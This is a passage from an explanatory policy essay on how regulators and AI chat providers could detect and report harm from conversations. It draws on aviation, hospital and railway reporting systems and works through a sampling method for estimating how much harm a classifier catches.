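The two approaches can therefore cover different events. A regulator could fine providers that conceal deaths and other severe harm, or that leave out known facts, as Cruise did. A separate body without enforcement powers could accept confidential reports of near misses from companies and their employees. India's approach would suit the second body. If it were used alone, companies could choose whether to report deaths, and the railway scheme shows how few may do so.

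### How much carries over to conversations

A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and birds or other animals, the highest capture rate in any of this evidence. These collisions leave physical traces, happen at a known moment, and have witnesses in several organisations, and more than ten reporting systems contributed to the FAA's data.

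Harm from a conversation looks much more like a drug reaction, because it is often delayed and hard to attribute. But reports of it are less informative than reports of a rare skin disease. A few reports of suicide among a popular chatbot's users can't show that the chatbot caused the deaths, because some of its many users would have died by suicide anyway.

The main advantage of chat systems over medicine is that providers can search their evidence automatically. Hospitals did not rely mainly on staff to report harm. Of the 94 harm events they captured, reviews of medical records flagged 54% and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. A chat provider can use both methods on every conversation it stores.

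However, automatic searches can repeat the hospitals' main mistake. If a company defines harm as explicit encouragement of suicide, its classifier will miss a polite answer to a suicidal user's question about life insurance, even if it searches a billion conversations. So providers still need reports from doctors, coroners and relatives.

Regulators of AI chat providers could also copy the inspector general's method by choosing cases independently, looking for harm, and then checking what the company had noticed. This would be harder because harm is much rarer in chats than in hospitals. The inspector general found 299 harm events among 770 patients. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, a random sample of 770 users would include about one of them, and the chatbot may have responded well to that person.

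To estimate what share of harmful conversations a provider's classifier catches, auditors can sample flagged and unflagged conversations separately. Suppose the classifier flags 2,000 of a million conversations. Auditors read 500 of the flagged ones and find that 300 are harmful, which suggests about 1,200 harmful conversations among the 2,000. They also read 5,000 unflagged conversations and find two harmful ones, which suggests about 400 more that the classifier missed. It would then have caught 1,200 of 1,600 harmful conversations, or 75%.

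Because the estimate rests on only two missed cases, the true figure could be from about 45% to 96%. If the auditors read 50,000 unflagged conversations and found 20 harmful ones, the range would narrow to roughly 66% to 83%. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 4,200 hours, or a year's work for two or three people.
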